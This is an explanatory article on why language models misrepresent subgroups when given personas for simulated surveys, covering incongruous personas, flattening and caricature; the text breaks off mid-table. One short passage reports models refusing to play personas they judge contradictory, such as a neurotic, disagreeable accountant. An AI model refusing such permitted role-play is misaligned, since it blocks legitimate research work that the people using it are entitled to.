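# Why language models misrepresent human subgroups when given a persona

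## How a language model is made to answer as a member of a group

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, the text a user supplies, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on all the text so far. After "Can you come", a model might rate "home" far above "bananas", but after "Can you eat", it would rate "bananas" higher. This example comes from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022; published in *Political Analysis* in 2023), which started much of the work on simulated survey samples.

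Persona conditioning uses this dependence. A researcher puts a persona, a description of a person, in the prompt, and the likely answers shift towards those the model associates with such a person. A model that answers survey questions this way, in place of a human, is a simulated respondent. Several hundred of them with different personas make up what Argyle and colleagues named a "silicon sample". The computer scientist Ben Recht surveys the practice in a blog post (Recht 2026, *Frontiers in Making up People*), and by October 2026 he could point to several startups and hundreds of research papers. The samples are cheap and fast, but they are weakest at representing subgroups, which are parts of the population that share an attribute such as party, race, age or income.

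### The prompt

A persona prompt for a current chat model might read as follows (the person and the question are invented):

> You are a 58-year-old white woman living in Ohio ...

The prompt usually combines a persona with a survey question. Verasight, a survey firm, sends its model the persona of a real person, the question and the response options. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee likewise told ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo to adopt a persona with demographic and political traits and then rate its feelings towards social groups.

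Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3, which came before chat assistants and continued whatever text it was given. So they wrote the persona in the first person, with lines such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican", and ended the text where the answer belonged. In one of their three studies, the persona was a mock interview in which the respondent had already answered eleven questions, and GPT-3 filled in the twelfth answer.

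Personas vary widely in how much detail they contain. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), an early set of simulated experiments, varied little more than a surname and a title such as Mr or Ms, yet the largest model still reproduced the findings of earlier human studies. The most detailed personas are used for digital twins. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) defines a digital twin as a model given rich information about one person so that it will mimic that person's behaviour.

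### Reading the answer

Once the prompt is in place, there are three ways to get an answer out.

The most direct method is to read the model's next-token probabilities. The researcher takes the probability of each answer letter, ignores every other token, and divides by the total so that the options sum to one. A single pass through the model then gives a distribution over the answers, such as 80% on A and 15% on B. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) uses this method and handles refusals separately. Argyle and colleagues used a similar method for votes, which had no answer letters. They added up the probabilities of all the tokens that stood for the same candidate, such as "Trump", "donald" and "republican", before rescaling.

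A researcher can also have the model generate one answer at a time, as it does in ordinary use, and build a distribution from many answers. Lowering a setting called temperature below 1 makes likely answers even more likely, so the answers vary less than the model's probabilities would imply. Argyle and colleagues set it to 0.7 and acknowledged that this reduced diversity.

The third way is to have the model write a free-text statement in the persona's voice. A rater then has to decide what position the statement takes. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, sampled 50 statements per persona and had GPT-4 judge which of two opposing positions on an issue each statement supported. Human workers also labelled 1,200 statements, and GPT-4's labels had an F1 score of 96.3% against theirs, where 100% would be perfect agreement.

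Liu and colleagues checked which stance each model favoured on a multiple-choice question with no persona, and which stance they could more easily get it to express in free text. The two matched 51.5% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Because the multiple-choice test used no persona, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of answer format. It is still a good reason not to assume that a model's multiple-choice answers predict what it writes in free text.

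### The human answers

Researchers judge a simulated group by comparing its answers with the real group's, and much of the evidence uses the American Trends Panel for that comparison. The Pew Research Center recruits this panel from randomly selected US adults and surveys its members repeatedly. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), 3,488 of the 4,069 panelists sampled in the June 2026 wave responded, and the margin of sampling error was 1.8 percentage points. The response rate was 3% after counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out. Pew weights the responses to correct for some of the resulting imbalance. The margin is much wider for small subgroups, and by the usual formula it is about seven points for a group of 200 respondents. Small gaps between a simulated subgroup and a real one may therefore be due to sampling error alone.

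Santurkar and colleagues turned 15 of the panel's polls into OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions with the weighted answers of 60 demographic groups. It covers only the United States and is only in English. Liu and colleagues drew their personas from it.

Other studies use the American National Election Studies, as Argyle and colleagues did, or the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. The best-known result on the General Social Survey concerns digital twins. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) recounts that Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed more than 1,000 people and gave the transcripts to a model, which then reproduced their survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. So if people repeated 80% of their own answers, the twins would have got 68% right.

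### Measuring the gap

The target for a simulated group is the distribution P(answer | group, question), the share of the group's real members who give each answer to a question. Researchers estimate it by adding up the survey weights of the members who chose each option. A model can miss this target even if each of its answers is one that some member of the group would give.

A digital twin has to give the answer that one particular person would give, while a simulated group only has to produce the right mix of answers. Argyle and colleagues said explicitly that their method did not imply the ability to simulate a specific person.

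They also recognized that the people who write text on the internet are not a cross-section of voters, so they took the personas' backstories from a representative survey. The estimated vote is the sum, over all backstories B, of P(vote | B) × P(B). The survey supplies the right P(B), the mix of people in the sample, but it doesn't correct P(vote | B), the model's estimate of how each sort of person votes. Any error in that estimate carries into the total.

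The gap between a simulated distribution and a human one needs a number. Opinion distance is the Wasserstein distance between the two, which is the least work it takes to turn one distribution into the other when moving a share of respondents by one step on the scale costs that share. Suppose conservatives answered the question about military spending like this:

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much | Not at all |
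|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human shares | .40 | .30 | .20 | .10 |
| Simulated shares | .80 | .15 | .05 | 0 |

The first row becomes the second if .15 of the group moves up one step from "a fair amount", .15 moves up two steps from "not too much", and .10 moves up three from "not at all". Multiplying each share by its number of steps gives .15 + .30 + .30, or 0.75 scale steps in total. A quicker way to get the same number is to add the differences between the two rows' running totals (.40, .25 and .10).

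Santurkar and colleagues chose this measure because survey options have an order. If every human said "a great deal", a model that always said "a fair amount" would be less wrong than one that always said "not at all", but a measure that only compares the share of answers each option received would score the two models equally. To get an alignment score, they divided the distance between the human and model answers by the longest possible distance (three steps here) and subtracted the result from one. The model that always said "a fair amount" is one step away, so it would score about .67.

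Opinion distance also detects errors that comparing averages would miss. If a group is split evenly between the two ends of the scale and its simulation is split evenly between the two middle options, both average 2.5, but their opinion distance is one full step.

### Why the early results looked good

Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real participants in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 election surveys and had it complete a sentence about how each person had voted. Mitt Romney received 39.1% of the simulated vote in 2012 and 40.4% of the vote participants reported. Donald Trump received 43.2% of the simulated vote and 47.7% of the reported vote in 2016, and 47.2% and 41.2% in 2020, an election held after GPT-3's training text ended. Person by person, simulated and reported votes correlated at 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94 in the three elections. In another of their studies, which cost $29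 to run on GPT-3, the model listed four words to describe each party's supporters. Human judges thought a person had written 61.2% of GPT-3's lists and 61.7% of the lists that people had actually written.

This understandably encouraged people, but the voting test was an easy one because the backstories included party and ideology, which strongly predict how an American votes. For strong partisans, the simulated vote matched the real one 97% of the time. For pure independents, whose party label doesn't help predict their vote, the match was 59%, 62% and 53% in the three years, when guessing would get 50%. Argyle and colleagues attribute this to independents being hard for anyone to predict. That is a fair explanation, but it leaves open how well the method works when members of a group disagree with each other, as they do on most survey questions.

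Tests with newer models and more topics have produced much worse results. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than using the survey's overall average for every group. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026), a Pew report, likewise found that surveys of digital twins estimated the public mood poorly.

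Recht distinguishes prediction from measurement, and considers language models excellent at forecasting things that will later be known, such as the results of experiments. The disputes are about whether the models can measure public opinion.

### Two different failures

A simulated group can go wrong in two ways, and the remedies for them need not be the same.

In one type of failure, the prompt states an unusual view and the model ignores it. For example, the persona is a political liberal who supports higher military spending, but the model writes a liberal's argument against it. Liu and colleagues, who tested such combinations, call this kind of persona incongruous. A single answer is enough to reveal the failure because the prompt states the view the model should have expressed.

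In the other case, the prompt leaves the view open and the model gives everyone in the group the typical answer. The woman in Ohio has said nothing about the military, so "a great deal" is a reasonable guess. It becomes a problem only when nearly every conservative persona gets the same answer. This loss of the variety of views within a real group is called flattening, and it can't be detected from a single answer. Recht gives the example of models treating all computer science professors in their forties who write a blog as one respondent. Smith (2026) found in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that simulated respondents in recent systems still tend to exaggerate the differences between subgroups and make some answers look almost universal.

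Flattening is awkward because it can improve a model's score on individuals. In the earlier example of the conservatives, if the model has only the group label, we can calculate the chance that a simulated answer matches a randomly chosen member's by multiplying each option's simulated share by its human share and adding the products.

| How the simulated respondents answer | Individual accuracy | Opinion distance |
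|---|---|---|
| In the human proportions | 30% | 0 |
| .80, .15, .05, 0 | 37.5% | 0.75 |
| Always "a great deal" | 40% | 1.00 |

A model that reproduces a group's distribution of answers perfectly gets fewer individuals right, on average, than one that always gives the group's most common answer. Each answer moved from a rarer option to the most common one raises expected accuracy, so the best strategy for guessing individuals is never to give a minority answer. A developer who selects models or prompts by individual accuracy will unintentionally favor those that leave out minority answers.

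Richer personas don't reliably ease the conflict, even though they give the model some grounds for telling one conservative from another. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, tested eleven models on questions about party preference, immigration and religion, and on reactions to a corporate scandal in China. Adding details to the persona generally made the models better at predicting individuals, with diminishing returns, but this improvement sometimes came with a worse match to the population. The match to the population levelled off at around 50 to 100 simulated respondents, and beyond that a larger sample mostly gave a steadier estimate with the same bias.

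## Personas whose traits conflict with the group stereotype

Some people hold views that are unusual for their group, and a persona can specify such a view. Liu and colleagues ran the main experiment on what models do with these personas. The seven models they tested are now outdated. They queried GPT-3.5 in February 2024, and the other six were versions of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. The method is much less dated, but nobody appears to have repeated it on a current model, so most of the direct evidence comes from this one experiment.

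### Which personas count as incongruous

Each persona combined a demographic with a stance. Liu and colleagues used six demographics in three pairs (liberal and conservative, Black and white, female and male) and took the stances from Pew polls on politics, race and gender. For each question, they turned the answers at the two ends of the scale into opposing stances. For example, one persona wants the US military greatly increased in size and another wants it greatly reduced. They used ten questions for each pair of demographics, for a total of 60 stances.

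They looked for questions that split the two groups as widely as possible. For each stance they calculated

divergence = P(stance | one group) − P(stance | the paired group)

and kept the stances where the difference was large. A stance is congruous with the group that holds it more often and incongruous with the other. Wanting a larger military is congruous for a conservative and incongruous for a liberal.

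Liu and colleagues then removed questions that Pew had put to only one of the groups, near-duplicates, and stances that more than 75% or fewer than 25% of respondents shared, since those weren't controversial enough. They also dropped any stance with less than 5% support in one of the groups, because an incongruous persona with such a rare stance might seem self-contradictory rather than unusual.

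Incongruity in this sense depends on how a group compares with other groups. In an invented example, 70% of Black respondents and 55% of white respondents agree with a statement. A white persona who agrees is incongruous, even though most white respondents agree too. If the figures were 40% and 20%, a Black persona who agreed would be congruous despite holding a minority view among Black respondents. Some of the experiment's incongruous personas may therefore be quite ordinary members of their group, and a model that fell back on the group's majority view would get them right by accident.

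In the political poll, 44.5% of self-described liberals and conservatives held at least one of the ten beliefs most closely tied to the other side. If the ten beliefs were independent, only about 6% of people would need to hold each one to produce that total. Real beliefs tend to cluster, so the true average is probably higher. Even so, a simulation could get a small share of its answers wrong and still misdescribe nearly half of its people.

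### How the experiment worked

Liu and colleagues asked each model for statements that the persona would agree with and other people would not. They paired each stance with two demographic groups and wrote each pairing with the demographic first and with the stance first, in case the order mattered. A fifth prompt gave the stance with no demographic. At 50 statements per prompt, 60 stances and seven models, the total came to 105,000 statements. They sampled at a temperature of 1 and discarded text that was too short or incomplete.

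From GPT-4's verdicts on which side each statement supported, they calculated a steerability score:

steerability = statements that support the persona's stance ÷ all statements × 100

A model that wrote for either side at random would score 50.

The design's most useful feature is that every stance appears with both groups in its pair. For example, a model writes about the same military question as a liberal and as a conservative, and GPT-4 scores both sets of statements against the same two stances. If a stance is hard to express or GPT-4 tends to misread statements about it, the problem affects both personas, so a difference between their scores should come from the label or from how the label and the stance combine.

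### What a conflicting label costs

Averaged over the seven models, the scores were as follows.

| Topic | No demographic | Congruous | Incongruous | Gap between congruous and incongruous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 | 16.6 |
| Race | 89.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 | 7.9 |
| Gender | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 | 4.7 |

Models were an average of 9.7 percentage points less steerable towards incongruous personas, based on the three gaps of 16.6, 7.9 and 4.7 points. This headline result is reported as 9.7%, but as a proportion of the congruous scores, the fall is about 11%.

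The first column shows the effect of the label. A persona given only a stance, such as pro-military, already gets a political score of 91.6. Adding a matching label, such as conservative, raises that by only 0.9, while a conflicting label lowers it by 15.7. On race and gender, a matching label makes practically no difference, while a conflicting one lowers the scores by 8.1 and 5.7 points. The gap between matching and conflicting personas therefore comes almost entirely from the drop caused by conflicting labels.

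Without a demographic in the prompt, 8.4% of the political statements did not express the requested stance, perhaps because the model misunderstood it or wrote something vague. The failure rate rose to 24.1% when the prompt included a conflicting label, so about two thirds of the failures in incongruous political personas are beyond what the same stances produce without a label. Liu and colleagues suspect that models overgeneralize from the label: most liberals oppose a larger military, so the word "liberal" makes an argument against one more likely, even when the prompt asks for the opposite.

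Two further results fit that account. The gap was largest for politics, where the labels best predict a person's views, and smallest for gender. Across individual stances, a conflicting label lowered the score more when the real groups disagreed more sharply, and the size of that disagreement accounted for about a third of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.325). In politics, 101 of the 140 combinations of model and stance showed a statistically significant difference between the congruous and incongruous personas.

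The political gap between congruous and incongruous personas ranged from 9.1 points for the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 2, a set of models that other researchers had fine-tuned from Llama 2, to 26.2 points for the 7-billion-parameter version. Nearly all of GPT-3.5's statements supported the requested stance when the political persona was congruous, compared with 83.5% when it was incongruous. On race, its gap was only 1.3 points. On gender, it scored slightly higher with incongruous personas, so the claim that every model does worse with them holds for politics but not for gender.

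An error like this may not show up in a poll total. Suppose 100 personas copy 100 real liberals, of whom 30 want a larger military and 70 want a smaller one, and each persona states its view. At the average political scores, the model writes a pro-military statement for about 23 of the 30 supporters and about 5 of the 70 opponents. The simulation therefore reports 28% support, which is so close to the true 30% that a researcher who checked only the total would see no problem. But it has missed seven supporters and counted five opponents as supporters. If the researcher then studied what sort of liberal wants a larger military, nearly a fifth of the people in the analysis would actually want a smaller one.

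### What fine-tuning changed

All seven models had been through post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Liu and colleagues used the six Llama-based models to compare three post-training methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's choices between answers to train a second model to score them, then trains the language model to score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of better and worse answers, without a scoring model.

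| Method | Models | Score with no demographic | Congruous minus incongruous, mean of three topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Tulu 2, two sizes | 81.1 | 10.7 |
| DPO | Tulu 2, two sizes | 87.8 | 10.6 |
| RLHF | Llama 2-Chat, two sizes | 90.3 | 10.0 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the rising scores in the third column to better instruction-following. The last column, calculated from the scores they report for each model, barely changes. Models trained with DPO or RLHF were better at expressing a stance in general, but a conflicting label still lowered their scores by about as much. Size made a bigger difference, at least in Tulu 2, where the mean gap was about 15 points in the small models and 6 in the large ones. In Llama 2-Chat, though, the small and large models had nearly the same gap, so bigger models don't always handle conflicting personas better. The researchers also acknowledge a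 weakness in the RLHF comparison. Llama 2-Chat and Tulu 2 were fine-tuned on different data, so the training method may not explain the difference between them.

The gains with RLHF were largest for stances that are more common among liberals and women. The average score for the view that legal same-sex marriage is very good for society was 71.6 with SFT and 87.0 with RLHF, while the average for the view that it is very bad was 76.8 with both. On immigration, the score for a path to citizenship was about ten points higher with RLHF, and the score for putting border security first was about four points lower. Military spending did not follow this pattern, as the scores for a larger and a smaller military were both 8.8 points higher with RLHF.

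These preferences among stances don't simply reflect the opinions a model gives in a survey. Besides the near-chance match described earlier, a model's multiple-choice probabilities accounted for only 1.8% of the variation in steerability scores. A model's difficulty in arguing for a stance therefore depends on the task and the persona, rather than on a fixed set of opinions that it refuses to argue against.

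High steerability also came with less varied statements. Liu and colleagues measured semantic diversity by converting each statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaging the distance between statements from the same prompt. Diversity was 0.535 for the large SFT model, 0.415 for the large Llama 2-Chat and only 0.186 for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was the best of the seven models at taking the requested side, but its 50 statements for a persona were close to being rewordings of a single statement. It would therefore be a poor choice for simulating 50 different liberals, despite its high steerability score.

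Statements from incongruous personas were slightly less diverse than those from congruous ones (0.416 against 0.431) and exaggerated the group's features less (0.114 against 0.146 on a measure of caricature). The lower caricature score makes some sense, because a liberal arguing for a larger military has less use for stock liberal phrases. But Liu and colleagues calculated these measures only from statements that supported the requested stance, so the comparison leaves out the most stereotyped statements, such as those in which the liberal persona reverted to the typical liberal view.

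### How far to trust the gap

Some of these failures may be realistic statements that were wrongly counted as misses. A real liberal who favours a larger military might well defend the idea cautiously, in liberal terms and with concessions to the other side. GPT-4 had to assign each statement to one stance or the other, so it could have counted such a statement as a miss. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 and people disagreed mostly over statements that mentioned both sides or were only loosely related to the stance. In one example, the writer wanted undocumented immigrants to become citizens, but only after a rigorous background check and a significant fine. GPT-4 classified this as support for citizenship, but human readers thought it sounded more like someone who wanted stronger enforcement.

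GPT-4 agreed well with people overall, although its F1 score of 96.3% slightly overstates the agreement. Most statements did support the requested stance, and if 85% of them did, a judge that always answered yes would get an F1 score of about 92%. GPT-4's Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was still high at 0.81, where 1 is perfect. The human labellers agreed with each other far less, with average kappas from 0.06 to 0.59 depending on the stance, though kappa can be very low when nearly all the labels are the same. The sample for this check left out statements marked as ambiguous and everything from the two SFT models, so it was somewhat easier than the full set.

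A human baseline would settle the objection. Nobody asked real liberals who favour a larger military to write statements, so we don't know whether GPT-4 would have scored them at 100 or at 85. A score of 85 would make 75.9 look much less alarming. Even so, realistic caution seems unlikely to explain the whole political gap. A conflicting label nearly tripled the share of misses, and the instructions called for a statement that other people would disagree with, which gives little reason to compromise.

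Liu and colleagues admit that reducing an issue to two opposing stances leaves out everyone in between. They measured how common a stance was by counting everyone on that side of the scale, but gave the persona the stronger wording. This counted people who thought a trend was "bad" as thinking it was "very bad". A few of the political stances, such as the belief that the Democratic party represents people like oneself very well, are also close to statements of party loyalty. Giving a conservative persona one of these is a harsher test than giving it a view on public services.

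Some of the gender stances are awkwardly worded negatives. For example, one persona believes that a lack of interest among women is *not* a reason for their underrepresentation in top business positions. With no demographic in the prompt, models scored between 48 and 60 on this stance, which is roughly what guessing would give. Such stances lower all the gender scores, leaving little room for a demographic label to lower them further. This may partly explain the small gender gap, as may the weaker link between a person's sex and their opinions.

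Finally, the experiment covered one country and very short personas, and each model wrote single statements outside any conversation. Liu and colleagues expected the same bias in more complex simulations, because a model that has trouble combining two traits is unlikely to do better with twenty. This is plausible but not certain, since a longer persona might include a reason why a liberal wants a larger military, such as a brother in the navy, and that reason could make the combination easier for a model to reproduce.

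The result is strongest as a claim about politics in models of that generation. Their scores fell when the label conflicted with the stance, usually by a meaningful amount, and fell further on more divisive questions. The exact size of the drop depends on binary judgements by GPT-4, with which people would sometimes have disagreed.

### Newer models

There seems to be no published replication on models from 2025 or 2026. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (October 2026) still cites the 2024 experiment for direct evidence that congruity affects text written in a persona's voice. Current models follow explicit instructions much better than Llama 2 did, and GPT-3.5 was already close to perfect on race and gender. It is therefore reasonable to expect a smaller gap today, at least for a task as simple as writing one statement, but this hasn't been tested.

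The closest thing to a replication is a baseline that Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026) measured before training their own system in *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*. Three small open models predicted Pew answers about equally well for congruous and incongruous personas, with differences of 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points. But Chu and colleagues call a persona incongruous when its answer differs from its group's most common one. All the accuracies were also below 30%, which left little room for them to fall.

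In *NepPlural*, a small Nepali study of frontier models, Nyachhyon, Khatiwada and Timilsina (2026) collected YouTube comments on the emigration of young Nepalis and sorted them by four traits: the writer's position on migration, main reason, values (individualist, or collectivist towards family or nation) and emotional tone. They wrote six personas with a target label for each trait. One persona is furious at corrupt politicians for driving young people out and wants to stay and fix the country. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash each answered six questions as each persona, in the mixture of Nepali and English that real commenters use, producing 108 comments. Three native speakers labelled them without knowing which model wrote each one or as which persona.

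The label most speakers chose matched the target position on migration in 59.3% of comments, the target values in 69.4%, the main reason in 75.0% and the tone in 76.9%. All four traits matched in only 33.3%. Nyachhyon and colleagues conclude that the models can adopt one trait reasonably well but struggle with four at once.

Their own numbers give that conclusion little support. If the four traits succeeded or failed independently, all four would be right in 0.593 × 0.694 × 0.750 × 0.769 of the comments, or about 24%, and the models did better than that. Errors on the individual traits are enough to produce a low score for the full persona, and nothing in the result suggests that combining the traits adds further errors. Some of the misses may also have come from the readers. When the same three speakers labelled real comments that carried a persona, they agreed only moderately with one another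 (a kappa of 0.42), so even a perfect imitation of a Nepali commenter would have lost points.

Nyachhyon and colleagues also looked for a congruence gap and found none. Three of their personas were individualist, practical and interested in the economic benefits of leaving. The other three were collectivist, with reasons such as patriotism or family duty. Models got the full persona right 33.3% of the time in both sets. This result should not be compared with the 2024 one, because the two papers use "congruent" differently. NepPlural treats a persona as congruent when it fits the outlook that researchers associate with Western models, whereas Liu and colleagues compared a stance with the views of the persona's own group. A patriotic Nepali who wants young people to stay has a non-Western outlook, but the parts of that persona don't conflict. NepPlural therefore tests whether a model favours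 familiar cultures, and provides little evidence about whether it can portray an unusual member of a group.

The probe was also too small to detect a gap of the earlier size. With 54 comments in each set, the 95% interval for the difference in full-persona scores ran from −18.5 to +18.5 points, wide enough to include even the 16.6-point political gap. Differences for individual models ranged from 16.7 points in favour of the Western-congruent personas to 22.2 points against them, but with only 18 comments per cell, Nyachhyon and colleagues sensibly treat them as noise.

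A much larger benchmark suggests that the best models can now follow several traits at once. In *AgentPersonaBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) hid traits such as a vegan diet in long personas and checked whether a model's choices respected them, for example when it ordered a meal. GPT-6 Astra passed 83.6% of the tasks that tested one trait and 80.6% of those that tested several. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model and one of the three in NepPlural, fell from 72.1% to 40.8%. Huang and colleagues warn that several checks are harder to pass together even when the traits don't interfere with each other, and that only a comparison of matched versions of the same scenario could show whether combining traits itself lowers performance. They don't report separate results for personas whose traits conflict with a stereotype, so the scores don't show how well models portray someone like a pro-military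 liberal.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, tested whether a persona's stated preference holds when another trait changes. They changed a trait, such as whether the persona had a high or low appetite for risk, and watched an unrelated choice, such as the colour of a phone case. Across five open models, when the persona had a clearly stated preference, the choice shifted noticeably in at most 3.6% of 477 test scenarios. When the persona was instead described as having no preference, the choice shifted in 37.7% to 76.3% of them, even though the models could correctly report that the persona had none.

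This is encouraging for personas with firm views, but less so for those in the middle. If political labels affect answers the way appetite for risk does, a liberal who says she has no strong opinion on the military may get a typical liberal answer more often than one who says she wants a bigger military. The 2024 experiment couldn't have detected this because it used only stances from the ends of each scale. Ren and colleagues didn't use demographic labels, and a political label may influence answers to a political question more than a taste for risk influences the choice of a phone case.

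Party labels still seem to have a strong effect on newer models. According to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), party identification accounts for 2.5 to 7.6 times as large a share of the variation in simulated answers as in human ones. In *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026), partisan personas on GPT-5.1 and Gemini received briefing material before answering questions about the two parties, but they followed partisan stereotypes where the briefing should have changed their answers. Answers moved in the wrong direction on questions about the opposing party with GPT-5.1, and on questions about the persona's own party with Gemini. These results show that a label can outweigh other relevant text in the prompt. They don't show that the models would ignore a direct statement of what the persona believes, since a briefing is weaker than such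 a statement.

Two demographic labels can also conflict with each other, even when the persona states no opinion. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) examined cases where a person's sex suggested one answer and their education another. A sensible guess would often be a milder version of one of the two views, but the models failed to combine the evidence into such an answer. Almost everyone belongs to groups whose typical views differ on some question, so this kind of conflict is probably far more common than an openly stated unusual view.

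Models sometimes make fewer unfounded inferences about users whose traits conflict with the group stereotype. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tested twelve models and found that the rate of such inferences was 44.8% for stereotypical personas and 37.0% for counter-stereotypical ones. The rate was lower for counter-stereotypical personas in every model. A profile that plainly conflicts with the stereotype may make a model less likely to use it to fill in other details. The study did not test whether a model could speak for such a person.

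Models occasionally refuse to play a persona they treat as contradictory. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports several such personas, including an accountant who was both neurotic and disagreeable. Such accountants exist, and the researchers had deliberately kept profiles like this one. A refusal is easy for anyone running a simulation to notice. But when a liberal persona argues against the view in its own prompt, the statement is fluent and believable, so they can catch the error only by checking the statement against the prompt.

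## Simulated groups that are too uniform and too predictable

Most personas contain no view on the question that follows, so the model has to supply one, and that is where flattening can occur.

### Caricature in free text

In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) looked for this problem in free text. They had GPT-4 write comments for an online forum on topics such as "Computers and Electronics". The comments it wrote as "a person" stayed on topic, while those it wrote as a nonbinary person turned to identity and LGBTQ+ activism.

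They call the second kind of comment a caricature. The text must be recognizable as the persona's (individuation) and must overstate the features that make it so (exaggeration). Individuation alone is harmless. A conservative's comment on taxes should differ from the average person's, and it becomes a caricature only when it is more about being conservative than about taxes.

To measure this, Cheng and colleagues generated three sets of 100 texts: one for the persona on the topic, one for an unspecified "person" on the same topic, and one for the persona with no topic. For individuation, they trained a classifier to tell the first set from the second and recorded its accuracy on texts it hadn't seen, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

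For exaggeration, they found the words that best distinguish the third set from the second. They averaged the embeddings of the persona's typical words and subtracted the average for the topic's typical words, which gives an axis running from topic to persona. The cosine similarity between a text and this axis shows which end the text leans towards. The score is

exaggeration = (s − t) ÷ (p − t)

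where s is the average similarity for the persona on the topic, t for the unspecified person on the topic, and p for the persona with no topic. At 0, the persona's comments read like anyone's comments on the topic. At 1, they read as if there had been no topic. With t = −0.2, p = 0.3 and s = 0.1, for example, the score is 0.6.

The classifier recognized all 14 personas better than chance. When the same personas answered Pew questions in an interview format, its accuracy was above 95% for every persona, partly because answers in that format varied so little. Exaggeration was highest on broad, uncontroversial topics such as health and fell as the topic became more specific, possibly because a broad topic leaves the model with little to write about except the persona.

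The measure can miss stereotypes because it compares GPT-4's writing only with other GPT-4 writing. When the prompt gave no topic, the woman persona praised her new vacuum cleaner, yet women had some of the lowest caricature scores. Because the comparison includes no human writing, a high score also doesn't show whether real members of the group would have written more varied comments. We need survey data to find that out.

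### How loosely people's opinions fit together

The standard account of how people's opinions relate to each other is much older than language models. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, used the word "constraint" for how well you can predict a person's other attitudes once you know one of them. Someone who opposes expanding Social Security, for example, is supposed to oppose steeply progressive taxes as well. Converse compared candidates for Congress in 1958 with a cross-section of the electorate on seven issues. These are the average strengths of association, where 0 is none and 1 is perfect:

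| | Among domestic issues | Among foreign issues | Between domestic and foreign issues | Between issues and party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | .53 | .37 | .25 | .39 |
| Public | .23 | .23 | .11 | .11 |

On average, a voter's views on two domestic issues were about as weakly related as a candidate's views on a domestic issue and a foreign one. A voter's party was a very weak predictor of their views.

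In interviews from 1956, Converse found that only about 2.5% of the public judged politics by an abstract standard such as the liberal–conservative scale. Another 9% mentioned such a standard but didn't rely on it much. One man called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood up for working men like him. He had never learned which opinions were supposed to go with the label, and he felt strongly that the government should leave electric power and housing to private business.

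A language model could have learned this from its training data. But the parties and the issues have changed since 1958, so a fair test of a current model should compare it with recent respondents rather than with the 1958 figures.

### Three political surveys

Bang, Kim and Min ran such a test in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. They gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real survey respondents and compared the models' answers with the respondents' own. The first survey came from a study of newspaper op-eds and asked 622 people 14 questions on subjects such as climate, taxes and veterans' care. The second was the 2024 General Social Survey, with 856 respondents and 12 questions. In the third, 1,284 people rated federal spending in five areas.

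The table shows four statistics for each simulated public, each divided by the same statistic for the real public, so a value of 1 means the two match.

| Model and survey | Correlation between unrelated issues | Gap between parties | Spread within parties | Variance explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, op-ed study | 1.73 | 1.84 | 0.91 | 3.18 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, General Social Survey | 2.36 | 1.39 | 0.83 | 2.46 |
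| Qwen3.8-27B, federal spending | 1.58 | 1.55 | 0.87 | 2.74 |
| Gemma-4-26B, op-ed study | 2.80 | 1.76 | 0.56 | 4.30 |
| Gemma-4-26B, General Social Survey | 3.23 | 1.56 | 0.63 | 3.21 |
| Gemma-4-26B, federal spending | 2.04 | 1.76 | 0.62 | 3.70 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, op-ed study | 4.65 | 2.23 | 0.41 | 7.56 |

Sampling error can't explain these ratios. When Bang and colleagues compared two samples of real people in the same way, the ratios stayed between 0.98 and 1.20.

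The first column shows Converse's constraint, measured between issues in different policy areas. Suppose 50% of the public supports a carbon tax and 50% supports more spending on veterans. If the correlation between the two answers is 0.15, then 42.5% of people support exactly one of the policies. If a simulation triples the correlation to 0.45, only 27.5% do. Simulated support for each policy is still 50%, so the error isn't visible in the totals. But a campaign looking for voters who agree with it on only one of the issues would underestimate how many there are.

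The other three columns are easiest to understand together. The gap is the distance between the average Democrat and the average Republican. The spread is the standard deviation within a party, roughly how far its members typically are from their party's average. The share of variance explained by party combines the two. For two parties of equal size, it is

R² = (gap ÷ 2)² ÷ [(gap ÷ 2)² + spread²]

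Here is an invented question on a seven-point scale, with a simulation that distorts the gap and the spread about as much as GPT-6.1-Sol did:

| | Democrats' average | Republicans' average | Spread within each party | Variance explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 10% |
| Simulation | 5.1 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 77% |

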